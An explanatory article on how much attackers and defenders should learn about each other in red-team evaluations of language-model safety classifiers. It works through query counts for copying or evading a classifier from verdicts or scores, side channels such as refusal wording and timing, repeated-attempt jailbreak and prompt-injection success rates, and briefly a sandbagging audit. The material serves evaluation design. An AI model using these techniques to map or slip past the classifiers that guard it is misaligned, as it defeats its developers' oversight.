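# Information Isolation Between Attacker and Defender in Red-Team Evaluations

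## The parties, the steps of a round, and what each side may see

In a red-team evaluation, one party deliberately attacks a system so that its owners learn where it fails before somebody hostile does. Most attacks on a language model are text requests worded to make it produce something its developers want it to refuse, such as malicious code or a fraudulent letter. Some developers add a classifier, a separate program that reads each request and either blocks it or passes it to the model. An attacker then has to get past both the classifier and any refusal by the model itself.

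The outcome of a red-team evaluation depends partly on what the attacker and defender know about each other. An attacker who has read the classifier's code has an easier job than one who learns only whether each input was blocked or allowed. A classifier whose builders studied the attacks beforehand will look better in the test than it would against attacks they had not seen. Information isolation means rules that limit this knowledge during an evaluation. In the strictest version, each side gets one bit per attempt, the decision to block or allow the current input, and has no record of earlier inputs.

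### The five roles

The vocabulary comes from security exercises. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a red team consists of mock attackers, and a blue team defends an organisation's systems against them. The *blue team* entry also describes a neutral white team that helps set and monitor the rules.

In tests of language models, the attacker can be a person, a program or another model, and each input it submits is a payload. The defender is the classifier or other guard that decides whether to let each payload through, together with the people who built it. The target is the model that answers the payloads the defender lets through. A judge scores whether the attack achieved its aim. A referee runs the evaluation, holds the full record and decides what to tell each side.

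One party may fill two of these roles. In NIST's *White Team* entry, the same group scores the teams, enforces the rules and handles every request for information. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between five attacking and five defending university teams. Each defending team supplied both the defender and the target by entering its own version of a coding model with any filters it had built around it. A refusal did not show whether a filter or the model had declined, so the attackers got no separate verdict from the defender.

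### One round, step by step

Suppose the attacker's task is to get the target to write a phishing email in a bank's name. The attacker writes a payload, though even this step can fail. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes a pilot of 15 conversations in which a language model fine-tuned for attacking wrote the payloads. In three rounds, that model declined to write one. All three were in conversations with the same target, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that target's measured resistance is partly due to attacks that never took place. A referee should log such a round as no attempt, because counting it as a successful defence overstates the target's resistance.

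The payload goes to the defender, which returns a verdict. Behind the verdict there is often a pair of numbers. The two guard models in *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) give one score to the label "unsafe" and another to the label "safe", and they block when

score(unsafe) − score(safe) > 0.

The verdict keeps only the sign of that difference, so a payload that almost got through and one that came nowhere close are both reported as "blocked". The verdict is also easy to misread. One of the guards emits two line breaks before its answer, and reading its output at the first position gave a block rate of zero, even though that guard blocks almost everything. A referee with this bug would pass false verdicts to both sides for the whole test.

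If the defender allows the payload, the target responds to it. The attacker has then achieved evasion, meaning that a harmful input got past the classifier, but the attack may still fail because the target can refuse on its own or give a useless answer.

The judge decides whether an attack succeeded, and judges vary a good deal. Owiredu-Ashley had three language models grade each reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (complete and directly usable), and counted a success when at least two of them gave a 4 or a 5. Sahai and colleagues ran an automatic code analyser first, then sent the conversations in which it found nothing to three human security experts and took the majority view. The contest in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) used a much simpler method. Attackers had to extract a secret from a model and submit what they had found to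 a separate judging endpoint.

The referee now holds the payload, the verdict and any scores behind it, any reason the defender gave, the target's answer and the judge's score. The last step of the round is feedback, where the evaluations differ most. In *CLaaS* (2026), which concerns models that keep learning from feedback while in use, the attacker learns whether the attack succeeded and receives the grader's comments and the other model's full reply. One of the feedback messages includes advice to aim at one of the "listed defender rules". Owiredu-Ashley's attacker received the conversation so far, including every reply from the target, but never the judges' scores.

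Feedback to the defender is a separate decision. The defender must see the current payload to decide whether to allow it. The referee does not have to tell the defender whether an allowed payload caused harm, who sent it, or what the same attacker tried before.

### The range of disclosure

A referee could disclose the defender's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), its design documents and the list of rules it enforces, all of which exist before the first payload. It could also disclose the verdict, the confidence score, the stated reason, the target's answer and the judge's score, which are new in each round, or the payload history, a record of earlier payloads and their verdicts that grows as the test goes on. The possible set-ups are listed below, roughly from the most open to the most closed from the attacker's side.

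| Set-up | What the attacker holds beforehand | What the attacker receives for each payload | Payload history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Weights, design documents, rules | Verdict, confidence score, reason, target's answer, judge's score | Yes |
| Documented defence | Design documents or rules, no weights | Verdict, reason, target's answer, judge's comments | Yes |
| Scored verdict | The task only | Verdict with a confidence score | Yes |
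| Ordinary user's view | The task only | A refusal or the target's answer | Yes |
| Verdict with history | The task only | Verdict | Yes |
| Bare verdict | The task only | Verdict | No |
| No answer | The task only | Nothing | No |

The middle of the table is not strictly ranked, because what helps an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. A confidence score helps an attacker who wants to map the classifier, even without the target's answer, but one who wants to know whether the target produced the harmful content is helped by seeing the answer, even without the score.

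The strictest arrangement in this range gives both attacker and defender only the bare verdict, without history. It is not an established standard, and well-documented contests that restrict information still reveal more. Sahai and colleagues shuffled the teams' identifiers so that nobody knew whom they faced, and kept the model's weights from the attackers. But the program that ran their matches gave each side the history of the current conversation at every turn, and from the second tournament onwards the attackers also had 200 unscored conversations per match-up to probe the defence. In the arena described in *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), the defender returns a reason and a confidence value with each decision.

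In an early image-recognition contest, the *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), attackers did not receive even a bare verdict from the classifier. Entrants submitted programs that had to alter pictures so that an "unknown classifier" would mislabel them. Each program received only the pictures and, in one track, the labels to aim for, so the result depended on whether an attack devised elsewhere would work on this classifier too.

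### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 studies of prompt-based attacks and defences, defines three levels of attacker access. Black-box access covers input and output only. Grey-box access adds limited signals such as log probabilities, the model's scores for the words it might produce next. White-box access covers parameters, architecture and gradients. Gradients matter most in practice because they let an attacker calculate which small change to a payload would help instead of guessing.

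*Ares* (2022), a framework for staging games between attacking and defending programs, distinguishes "soft" black boxes, which return probabilities, from "hard" ones, which return only the predicted label. A verdict is a label with two possible values, so an attacker under the bare-verdict rule faces a hard black box. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) calls the same condition "hard-label" and argues that it is the most realistic black-box assumption.

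Papers define these terms differently. The soft black box in *Ares* is a grey box under Hong and colleagues' definition. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), on automated penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system), uses "grey-box" for testers who start with partial knowledge, usually to imitate an insider with legitimate access. This usage depends on what testers know beforehand, not on the signals they get during the test. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) criticised inconsistent use of "black box" and urged researchers to specify the exact access they allow.

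More important for isolation, none of the three labels covers the query budget, the payload history or the defender's knowledge of the attacker. In the SaTML contest, for example, attackers had black-box access in both a reconnaissance phase and a scored phase. During reconnaissance they could interact freely with the final defences, while in the scored phase they used the same interface but had a limited number of interactions. An attacker who skipped the first phase would have known far less in the second, even though the access level was the same in both. Hong and colleagues sensibly conclude that query budgets and judge settings are part of the result, and that two attack success rates are directly comparable only when such settings match.

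Penetration testers had earlier classified tests by what both sides know. ISECOM's *OSSTMM 3* (2010), an open manual of security testing, calls a test "blind" when the tester starts with no knowledge of the defences but the organisation knows every detail of the audit in advance. In a "double blind" test, the tester also starts with no knowledge of the defences, and the organisation is not told the scope or methods in advance. The manual describes a blind audit as primarily a test of the tester's skill. It instructs outside reviewers who cannot establish the type of a test to treat it as blind, the type with the least merit as a thorough examination. The practitioners interviewed for *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023) also favoured giving testers more information. They overwhelmingly recommended moving from black-box towards white-box testing, because it saves time and money and can cover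 more of the system. Double-blind testing is the closest earlier practice to isolating both sides, but it is less strict because it does not stop the tester from keeping notes.

### Three reasons to isolate

If blindness makes a test less thorough and scarce feedback slows the attacker's learning, an evaluator needs a reason to accept these limits. People offer three reasons, which justify different rules.

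One reason to limit what the attacker sees is to protect the classifier's rule. If the classifier is going to guard a real product, whatever the attacker learns about it could still be used after the test. The attacker might reverse-engineer it, using its answers to work out the decision rule or build a copy. Its stated reasons are therefore an obvious thing to withhold. *GreyZone* (2026) reports a case in which an automated red-teaming tool used diagnostic messages from an application to refine its request. The tool didn't obtain the credential it was after, so the case is evidence that such messages steer an attacker, but not that they are enough for a breach. The same concern extends to model weights. According to Sahai and colleagues, Amazon built a new model for the defending teams in its challenge because the attackers would quickly have recognised any openly available one and could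 then have worked on its internals directly.

Another reason is to keep the test valid for later use. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* says that when the attacker moves first and the defender reacts, the defender's task is easy: "just train on the attacks". A defender that has done so will pass the next run of the same test without necessarily being any better against new attacks, so evaluators hold out attacks that the builders never see. Attackers can also fit themselves to a test. Sahai and colleagues hid the opponents' identities because they wanted methods that work broadly rather than ones tailored to a single bot's weaknesses. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the judges' scores partly so that the attacker could not adapt to the scoring. Timing rules also help. For the 2026 edition of its challenge, Amazon forbids teams to modify their systems during a tournament round but lets them improve between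 rounds, and it reserves the right to decide whether they receive evaluation results at all.

The remaining reason to withhold information is to imitate an outsider. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the blue team had to find out which models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The experimenters kept the red team's strategies and training data from the blue team to simulate external evaluators with no grounds to trust the model. Blue-team members who believed they had come across any of this information had to disclose it.

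These reasons do not always support the same rule for a given item. An outsider attacking a real service does not have the classifier's design documents, so withholding them serves both realism and secrecy. But the outsider does see the target's answer whenever a payload gets through, so giving the attacker only a verdict makes the test less realistic. The conflict is clearest for the payload history. Real attackers can record what they tried and what came back, so withholding the history also makes the test less realistic. An evaluator who does so has to justify the rule by the protection it gives the classifier or by the later usefulness of the test.

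## How much a blocked-or-allowed verdict reveals

How well hiding a classifier's score protects it depends on how many blocked-or-allowed verdicts an attacker needs to work out the rule or to find one harmful payload that gets through. Both numbers can be calculated for very simple classifiers. The toy figures below show why a score reveals so much more than a verdict, and why an attacker can still learn something from verdicts alone. They do not predict how long a real classifier would resist attack, because the classifiers that guard language models are far more complicated.

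### Finding a hidden cut-off

Suppose a classifier gives every payload a whole-number score from 1 to 1,000 and blocks any payload that scores at or above a cut-off. The attacker understands the scale and can write a payload with any score, but does not know the cut-off. There are 1,000 possible rules, one for each possible cut-off.

The attacker's best method is to halve the range each time. If the cut-off is 620, a payload at level 500 gets through, so the attacker knows the cut-off is between 501 and 1,000. The classifier blocks a payload at 750, which leaves 501 to 750. It also blocks one at 625, which leaves 125 possibilities. Seven more verdicts reduce these to one, so the attacker finds the cut-off with ten verdicts in total.

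No method can guarantee identifying one rule among 1,000 in fewer than ten verdicts. Each verdict has two possible values, so n verdicts can come out in at most 2^n ways, and the attacker cannot tell apart more rules than there are outcomes. Telling apart M rules therefore takes at least log2 M verdicts. For 1,000 rules, log2 M is 9.97, which rounds up to ten. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) give the same count in a general form in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*. Narrowing a range from width G to width η by halving takes log2(G/η) steps, rounded up, and no other search does better in the worst case.

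This number is a minimum, and some rules need many more verdicts. Suppose the classifier allows exactly one of 1,000 payloads and blocks the other 999. There are still 1,000 possible rules, so the minimum is still ten. But each blocked payload eliminates only one possibility, and an unlucky attacker will need 999 verdicts. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) shows that some classifiers have no efficient attack, using the similar example of a filter with yes-or-no features that allows only two inputs. An attacker who already has one of them can find the other only by a lucky guess or by searching through the possible combinations. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature and is about a million for 20 features.

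The two toy classifiers differ in how evenly their verdicts split. A verdict carries a full bit of information only when "blocked" and "allowed" are equally likely, as they are when each query halves the range. If the classifier blocks 99 of every 100 payloads an attacker submits, the average verdict carries only about 0.08 bits.

The figure of ten also depends on the attacker remembering earlier verdicts and using them to choose each new payload. An attacker who had to submit every payload before seeing any verdict would need 999 to be sure of the cut-off.

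### Scores against verdicts

If the cut-off classifier returned a score equal to the payload's level minus the cut-off, one query would reveal the cut-off. For example, if a payload at level 500 scored −120, the attacker could calculate that the cut-off is 620.

The comparison is more informative for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of a payload by a weight, adds up the results and an offset, and blocks if the total is above zero. With 20 features,

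score = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + w20·x20 + b.

The attacker knows the payload's features, the x's, but not the 20 weights or the offset b. Each exact score for a known payload gives one linear equation in these 21 unknowns, so 21 scores determine the whole rule, provided that none of the equations can be derived from the others.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this method on logistic regression, a common classifier that reports its confidence as 1/(1 + e^(−score)). An attacker can invert that formula to recover the score. The attack requires no adaptation, because the attacker can choose all 21 payloads at random and send them in one batch.

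A verdict gives only the sign of the total. Doubling every weight and the offset changes none of the verdicts, so the attacker can never learn the overall scale, but does not need it to copy the rule. Fixing one weight at 1 or −1 leaves 20 unknown numbers, 19 weights and the offset. The attacker can find each by halving, as with the cut-off, at a cost of log2(1/error) verdicts, where the error is a fraction of the range in which the number could have been. The total is roughly

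20 × log2(1/error).

At an error of 0.001, the logarithm is about 10, so the attacker needs about 200 verdicts. The counting argument gives nearly the same minimum. If each of the 20 numbers has 1,000 distinguishable values, there are 1,000^20 possible rules, and log2(1,000^20) is about 199.

When the score is hidden, an attacker needs about ten times as many queries to copy this classifier. This helps the defender only to a limited extent, because the number of queries grows slowly as the copy becomes more accurate. Reducing the error a thousandfold, to one in a million, only doubles the number of queries to 400.

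The estimate of 200 rests on several assumptions:

- The attacker knows what the 20 features are and that the rule is linear.
- The attacker can set each feature to any value without disturbing the others.
- The attacker starts with one payload that the classifier blocks and one that it allows, and has a rough range for each unknown. Finding a first feature that affects the verdict can take up to 20 further queries.
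- The classifier always gives the same verdict on the same payload and does not change during the attack.

Lowd and Meek make similar assumptions and call the free choice of inputs an idealisation. This idealisation fits text poorly, because somebody rewording a phishing email cannot raise one internal feature of a neural network without changing the rest. Tramèr and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem, in which the service converted categories such as occupation into numerical features and the attacker could choose only the categories. Lowd and Meek's method does not work under that restriction, but a different method, which repeatedly retrained a copy and queried the points where the copy was least certain, lost almost no accuracy.

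A defender could break the last assumption by deliberately giving some wrong verdicts, but the gain is too small to justify the harm. Flipping one verdict in ten at random reduces the information in each to at most 0.53 bits, which raises the minimum for the linear classifier from about 200 to about 375 verdicts. It also lets through a tenth of the harmful payloads that the classifier would have caught. Changing the classifier might work better, though Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of the current filter would help against a retrained one.

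### Measured costs of copying a classifier

In 2016 the machine-learning services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML returned a confidence value with each prediction. Tramèr and colleagues trained models on public data and measured how many queries it took to copy them, first with these values and then with only the predicted label. The averages are below.

| Classifier copied | Queries with confidence values | Queries with labels only |
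|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 (exact copy) | About 2,050 (Lowd and Meek's method) |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 (exact copy) | 26,000 (over 99.9% agreement) |
| Small neural network, 20 hidden units | 5,410 (over 99.9% agreement) | 108,200 (99.2% agreement on test data) |

The 41 queries are one per unknown, as the theory requires. The 2,050 verdicts are about 50 per unknown, compared with ten in the toy calculation. A stricter standard of precision would explain some of that difference, since each further halving of the error takes one more query per unknown. An attacker who accepted an imperfect copy needed far fewer queries. The retraining method produced a copy that matched the original on over 99% of tested inputs after 827 queries.

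The neural networks were harder to copy because choosing queries near the boundary between the classes worked little better than choosing them at random, within the query budgets tested. How many queries halving saves depends on knowing the shape of the rule well enough to pick an informative next payload, so halving is less effective when the boundary is more complicated.

A referee can also release a rounded score, which reveals less than a full score but more than a bare verdict. Amazon reported values to 16 significant digits, which can carry up to 53 bits, and BigML reported five decimal places. When Tramèr and colleagues rounded the values for the multi-class regression models to four or five places, the attack worked as well as before. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used only labels. For this kind of classifier, a referee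 who releases a coarse confidence value gives up much of the protection of a bare verdict. Rounding was more effective against the attack on most of the decision trees they tested, which sort inputs by a series of questions. That attack used confidence values to recognise which branch an input had reached, and rounding gave more branches the same value.

These models were small by current standards. A guard model might have a billion parameters. If every setting of those parameters gave a different rule, and the attacker wanted to know each one to one part in a thousand, the counting argument would require about ten billion verdicts. An attacker is unlikely to try to copy such a model exactly, and usually doesn't need to.

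### Evasion without a copy

The classifier in the earlier example has a cut-off at 620. Suppose any payload at level 400 or above is harmful enough for the attacker's purpose. If the attacker submits one at level 400 and it gets through, the attacker has evaded the classifier after a single verdict, but still cannot tell which of 600 possible cut-offs is the real one. Evasion did not require reverse-engineering the rule, which would have taken up to nine or ten more queries.

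The example is easy for the attacker because the weakest useful payload happened to be well below the cut-off. In general, an attacker starts with an input that the classifier blocks and wants to change it as little as possible, since each change may make it less useful. For example, a spammer who removes the product's name from an advertisement may get it delivered, but readers won't know what to buy. Lowd and Meek formalize this by assigning a penalty to each change from the ideal input and asking how many queries an attacker needs to find an allowed input whose penalty is close to the lowest possible.

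For linear classifiers with continuous features, they proved that an attacker can get as close to the lowest cost as desired with a number of queries that grows only polynomially, which complexity theory counts as efficient. The attacker in their proof reverse-engineers the classifier by estimating its weights. For yes-or-no features, they showed that an attacker can evade the classifier efficiently without knowing which features matter, provided all changes cost the same. Deciding whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But the attacker can still find an allowed input with at most twice the minimum number of changes, again with polynomially many queries.

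Lowd and Meek simulated a spammer attacking two spam filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 features. The spammer saw only whether each message got through, and could add or disguise words from a list. One list had 23,000 dictionary words and two had 1,000 words each. In a typical successful run, the spammer changed between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter and the list, which was within 17% of the smallest possible number. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 with a short list to 261,000 with the dictionary, and the worst run needed about 6.5 million. Successful attacks with a short list left nearly all of the filter's features unexamined.

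Lowd and Meek's medians exclude runs in which the spammer could not find a single word that changed the verdict, which made up 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other. But they designed the method to be easy to analyse, and say that an attacker who knew something about email could succeed with far fewer queries.

Nelson and colleagues extended the result to classifiers for which either the blocked or the allowed region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ball is convex but a ring is not. Linear classifiers meet this condition, as do many detectors that draw a boundary around normal behaviour and flag everything outside it.

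Their argument is easiest to follow when the blocked region is convex and the attacker measures the total change to an input by adding up the sizes of the changes to its features. The attacker wants to know whether any input within a total change of C gets through. With 20 features, the attacker only needs to test 40 inputs, each of which moves one feature up or down by C. If the classifier blocks all 40, convexity guarantees that it blocks every input within a total change of C. If it allows one, the attacker has an evasion and can try a smaller C. Ten rounds take at most 400 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a faster version and prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than there are features. Copying a convex boundary in full, by contrast, can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features.

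Evasion sometimes takes many more queries than this. When the allowed region is the convex one, the number of queries in Nelson and colleagues' method grows with the fifth power of the number of features, which for 20 features is 3.2 million before any other factors. If the attacker measures the size of a change by straight-line distance instead of the sum of the changes to each feature, evading a convex blocked region can also take exponentially many queries. All of these results assume a fixed classifier and an attacker who may submit any input. Nelson and colleagues chose these conditions to study the worst case for the defender, and disregarded whether the defender would notice the attack.

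A partial copy of a classifier can still help an attacker evade it. Tramèr and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Papernot and others, whose substitutes for neural networks agreed with the originals on only about 80% of test inputs. Inputs designed to fool the substitute still had a high probability of fooling the original. Even if nobody has reproduced a classifier's rule, an evaluator therefore cannot conclude that the classifier is safe.

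### Attacks that see only "accept" or "reject"

The theory above assumes the attacker knows a good deal about the classifier's form. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) assumes less. Its attacker knows the number, type and range of the features, from publications or educated guessing, but not the kind of classifier, its parameters or its training data. The only feedback is "accept" or "reject". The attacker can make a limited number of probes before running out of resources or getting caught, and keeps the results. Apart from the knowledge of the features, this matches the set-up in which an attacker gets a verdict with history.

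Sethi and Kantardzic's attacker also has a looser goal than Lowd and Meek's spammer. It can use any input that the classifier wrongly accepts, while the spammer has to disguise one particular message with as few changes as possible. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that their attacker needs only a fair idea of which inputs the classifier accepts as legitimate, not a perfect copy of the classifier.

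*'Security Theater'* (Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu, 2018) tested two such attacks on ten datasets. Seven were standard classification problems, and three came from security, covering spam, network intrusion and bot detection. One attack collected inputs that the classifier accepted and generated new ones close to them. The other trained a copy of the classifier on its verdicts and used the copy to check new inputs before submitting them. Each was allowed 1,000 probes and then produced 2,000 inputs for the attack itself.

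On average, 97.7% of the inputs from the first attack and 91.2% of those from the second got past a linear classifier. The quality of the copy had surprisingly little effect on these rates. On one dataset, the copy labelled only 42% of the original data correctly, which is worse than chance, but 99% of the inputs it had approved still got through.

These percentages probably overstate the danger. The formula counts every generated input that the classifier accepted as a success, and neither attack checks whether the input would do any harm. An innocent email that a spam filter delivers would therefore count as a success. These figures can't be compared with evasion in a red-team evaluation unless a judge confirms that the accepted inputs are harmful. The high success rate of inputs generated close to known legitimate ones is especially hard to interpret, since a good classifier should accept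 many such inputs.

The results also depended heavily on the type of classifier. When Sethi and colleagues replaced the linear model with a decision tree, the averages across the ten datasets fell to about 83% and 62%. On the spam data they fell from 93% and 71% to 8% and 11%, with the same number of probes and the same one-bit feedback. An evaluator who knows only that the attacker received blocked-or-allowed verdicts cannot tell how well a particular classifier will resist attack.

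### Information that travels with the verdict

The calculations above assume that the attacker receives only one bit per response. A real system may unintentionally reveal much more. If an attacker can distinguish five kinds of response instead of two, each response can carry up to 2.3 bits.

BigML, one of the services that Tramèr and colleagues studied, shows how much such extras can matter. Its responses listed the features that the decision tree had consulted, and it accepted inputs with some features left blank. An attack that used both facts copied a tree for classifying tax data with 29,609 queries, compared with 101,057 without them. Removing the confidence value from these responses would not have reduced them to bare verdicts, because they would still have listed the features.

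When a classifier guards a language model, the wording of refusals can reveal more than the verdict. A system may use one message for fraud and another for malware, which reveals the category, or the target may generate a new refusal each time and include the reason. The referee can prevent both leaks by sending the same fixed text for every blocked payload and treating error messages the same way.

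Response time can also reveal some of the information that the referee meant to withhold along with the score, though this leak is less obvious. If a system runs a quick check first and a slower one only in doubtful cases, the attacker can infer from a delay that the payload was a doubtful case. To prevent this, the referee can hold every verdict until a set time has passed or return verdicts in batches. The set time has to be long enough for the slowest check, which slows the whole evaluation.

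The attacker may also be able to tell which layer of the defence blocked a payload. Many systems have a classifier on the input, the target's own training to refuse, and another classifier on the output. A reply that breaks off halfway looks different from a request that never reached the target. Returning a single verdict for all the layers hides this difference, as happened to some extent in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge. But "blocked" then means only that some part of the system stopped the payload, so a referee who wants to measure a classifier alone needs to record each layer's decision separately, where the attacker cannot see it.

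The referee in an evaluation can close off all of these because every response passes through the referee. This is harder in a public product, because ordinary users benefit from quick answers and from knowing why the system refused their request.

### The price of an attack in queries

Whether one bit per query is enough for the attacker depends on the query budget. The Amazon challenge allowed 200 practice conversations per opponent. If each had returned only a verdict, that would have been about enough to copy the toy linear classifier with 20 features, but the easiest of Lowd and Meek's spam filters typically required 9,000 queries. A referee who sets a budget in the hundreds can therefore expect bare verdicts to substantially protect a complicated classifier against systematic search, but not against a lucky early guess.

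A public service has no such natural limit, since an attacker can open several accounts and automate the work. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated attack given one bit per query had succeeded against deployed classifiers after hundreds of thousands of queries. Its researchers recommend monitoring across queries. Returning only a verdict increases the number of queries an attack needs, in some cases by a factor of a hundred, but an attacker who can make enough queries may still succeed.

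## What changes when the attacker keeps no payload history

An attacker can find a cut-off among 1,000 possibilities in ten queries by halving the range each time, because it remembers each verdict and uses it to choose the next payload. The strictest form of isolation removes that record, so the attacker has to write every payload as if it were the first.

### Guessing at the cut-off

In the earlier example with a cut-off of 620, an attacker who remembers that a payload at level 500 got through has ruled out half of the 1,000 possibilities. Without that memory, the attacker faces all 1,000 again when writing the next payload, and again after every later verdict. This attacker never holds more than one bit of information about the rule, however long the test lasts.

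With nothing to guide the choice, the attacker can only pick levels at random. Each pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on 620, so it takes 1,000 tries on average, and the attacker won't notice when it happens because the classifier also blocks payloads at the 380 levels above. To recognise the cut-off, the attacker has to hold two verdicts at once, that the classifier blocks 620 and that it allows 619, so no number of queries is enough to reverse-engineer the rule without a record.

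Losing the payload history affects evasion much less. If payloads are again harmful enough from level 400 upwards, the classifier allows 220 of those 601 levels, so an attacker who picks among them at random has about a 37% chance on each try. The attacker can expect to get a harmful payload through in about three tries without using earlier verdicts.

How many queries a record saves also depends on how much one blocked payload reveals about the others. In the earlier example of a classifier that allows exactly one payload out of 1,000, a blocked payload reveals almost nothing. An attacker who picks at random and keeps no record needs 1,000 tries on average. An attacker with a record needs about 500, only because it never repeats a payload. It doesn't need the verdicts to avoid repeats, since an attacker who knows the attempt number can work through a list in order. A referee who withholds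 the payload history therefore has a reason to withhold the attempt number too.

### The formula for independent attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 0.01 and k is 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. It reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after 299. The attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts, so the hundredth payload is as likely to fail as the first. Withholding the history does not prevent evasion if the query budget is large and p is above zero.

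In a sequential search, each verdict roughly halves the number of possible cut-offs and so doubles the attacker's chance of guessing the right one. That chance is 1 in 1,000 before any verdicts, 1 in 500 after one, and 1 in 250 after two. After ten, the attacker is certain. Ten independent guesses would include the right value only 1% of the time.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. If a deterministic classifier blocks a payload once, it will block every exact copy, so 100 copies count as one attempt. A language model that writes payloads without a history may produce near-duplicates because it can't compare new payloads with earlier ones. A referee who reports 100 attempts should check how many were substantially different.

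### Why measured success rises more slowly

In published tests, attackers who try repeatedly usually succeed less often than the formula predicts from the success rate for one attempt. Three examples come from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tried to make an assistant built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks. CAISI ran each attack 25 times because a model can respond differently to the same input, according to its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan with up to 100 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026)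 has more recent figures, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column below applies the formula to the average rate for one attempt.

| Model attacked | Success with one attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Success by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
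| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Attackers who learned between attempts would have pushed the measured rates up, so learning can't explain the shortfall. The likely explanation is that p differs between test cases. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time on half of the cases and never on the other half, so the average for one attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker has succeeded on 87% of the vulnerable cases, or 43% of all cases, while the formula gives 63% for a uniform 1%. If an attack instead always works on one test case in 100 and never on the rest, its overall success rate stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes.

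Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how the average behaves in general. They used data on attempts to get several models, among them versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, to answer 159 harmful requests. For each single request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula requires. The average over all requests improved much more slowly. For most of the models it followed a power law,

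−log(average success rate) ≈ a·k^(−b),

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the kind of attack. When success is high, the left-hand side is nearly equal to the average failure rate.

The power law comes from requests with a very small p, which make up more and more of the remaining failures as k grows. For example, if p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^k is 1/(k + 1). One attempt then fails 50% of the time, nine attempts all fail 10% of the time, and 99 attempts all fail 1% of the time. If p were 0.5 for every request, nine attempts would all fail only 0.2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1). The smaller b is, the more requests there are with p near zero.

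One model in their data, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the power law, and the average success rate of attacks against it rose faster than for the other models. The attackers succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average.

A single average success rate is therefore a poor basis for predicting what a patient attacker without a history will achieve. A referee needs the rate for each test case. When attempts are independent, those rates let a short test predict the result of a longer one. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the single-attempt rates and used it to estimate b. On synthetic data, where they knew the true value, their error was about a tenth of the error from the usual method, which fits a line to the averages. Their method requires p to stay fixed for each test case, so it doesn't work for an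 attacker who improves with each verdict.

### Equal numbers of queries, with and without earlier results

To measure how much a payload history helps an attacker, an evaluator has to give attackers with and without one the same query budget. *MT-JailBench* (2026) makes the same point about multi-turn attacks.

OpenAI ran a comparison of this kind while developing GPT-Red, a model trained to attack its other models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). The attacker was a different language model that does not refuse harmful tasks, and its weights stayed fixed. A model from the GPT-5 series was both defender and target. Each test case was a conversation with a high-priority instruction, for example in the developer's system message, and an empty slot in a lower-priority message. The attacker had to fill the slot with text that would make the model break the instruction.

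In one condition, the attacker made N independent attempts. In the other, it made N queries in sequence, could see the earlier results, and could revise its text after each query. An attack counted as successful on a test case if at least one attempt worked. The success rate rose with N in both conditions, but it was higher for the sequential attacker at the same N, and the gap was largest when N was high.

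One would expect this if independent attempts soon use up the easy cases while a sequential attacker can raise its chances on the hard ones. But the sequential attacker's tool could return far more than "blocked" or "allowed", including the defending model's full response, its token probabilities and judges' comments. Wallace and colleagues' result therefore supports the claim that a history with rich feedback helps, but does not show how much a history of verdicts alone would help. A cleaner test would return only the verdict to both attackers and show just one of them its earlier payloads and verdicts.

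Their examples do show how a model uses such a record. In one, GPT-Red found a secret four-digit PIN by n-ary search, which divides the remaining range into several parts at each step instead of two. With 10,000 possible PINs, halving the range each time would take at most 14 answers and splitting it ten ways would take four, whereas random guessing takes 10,000 tries on average.

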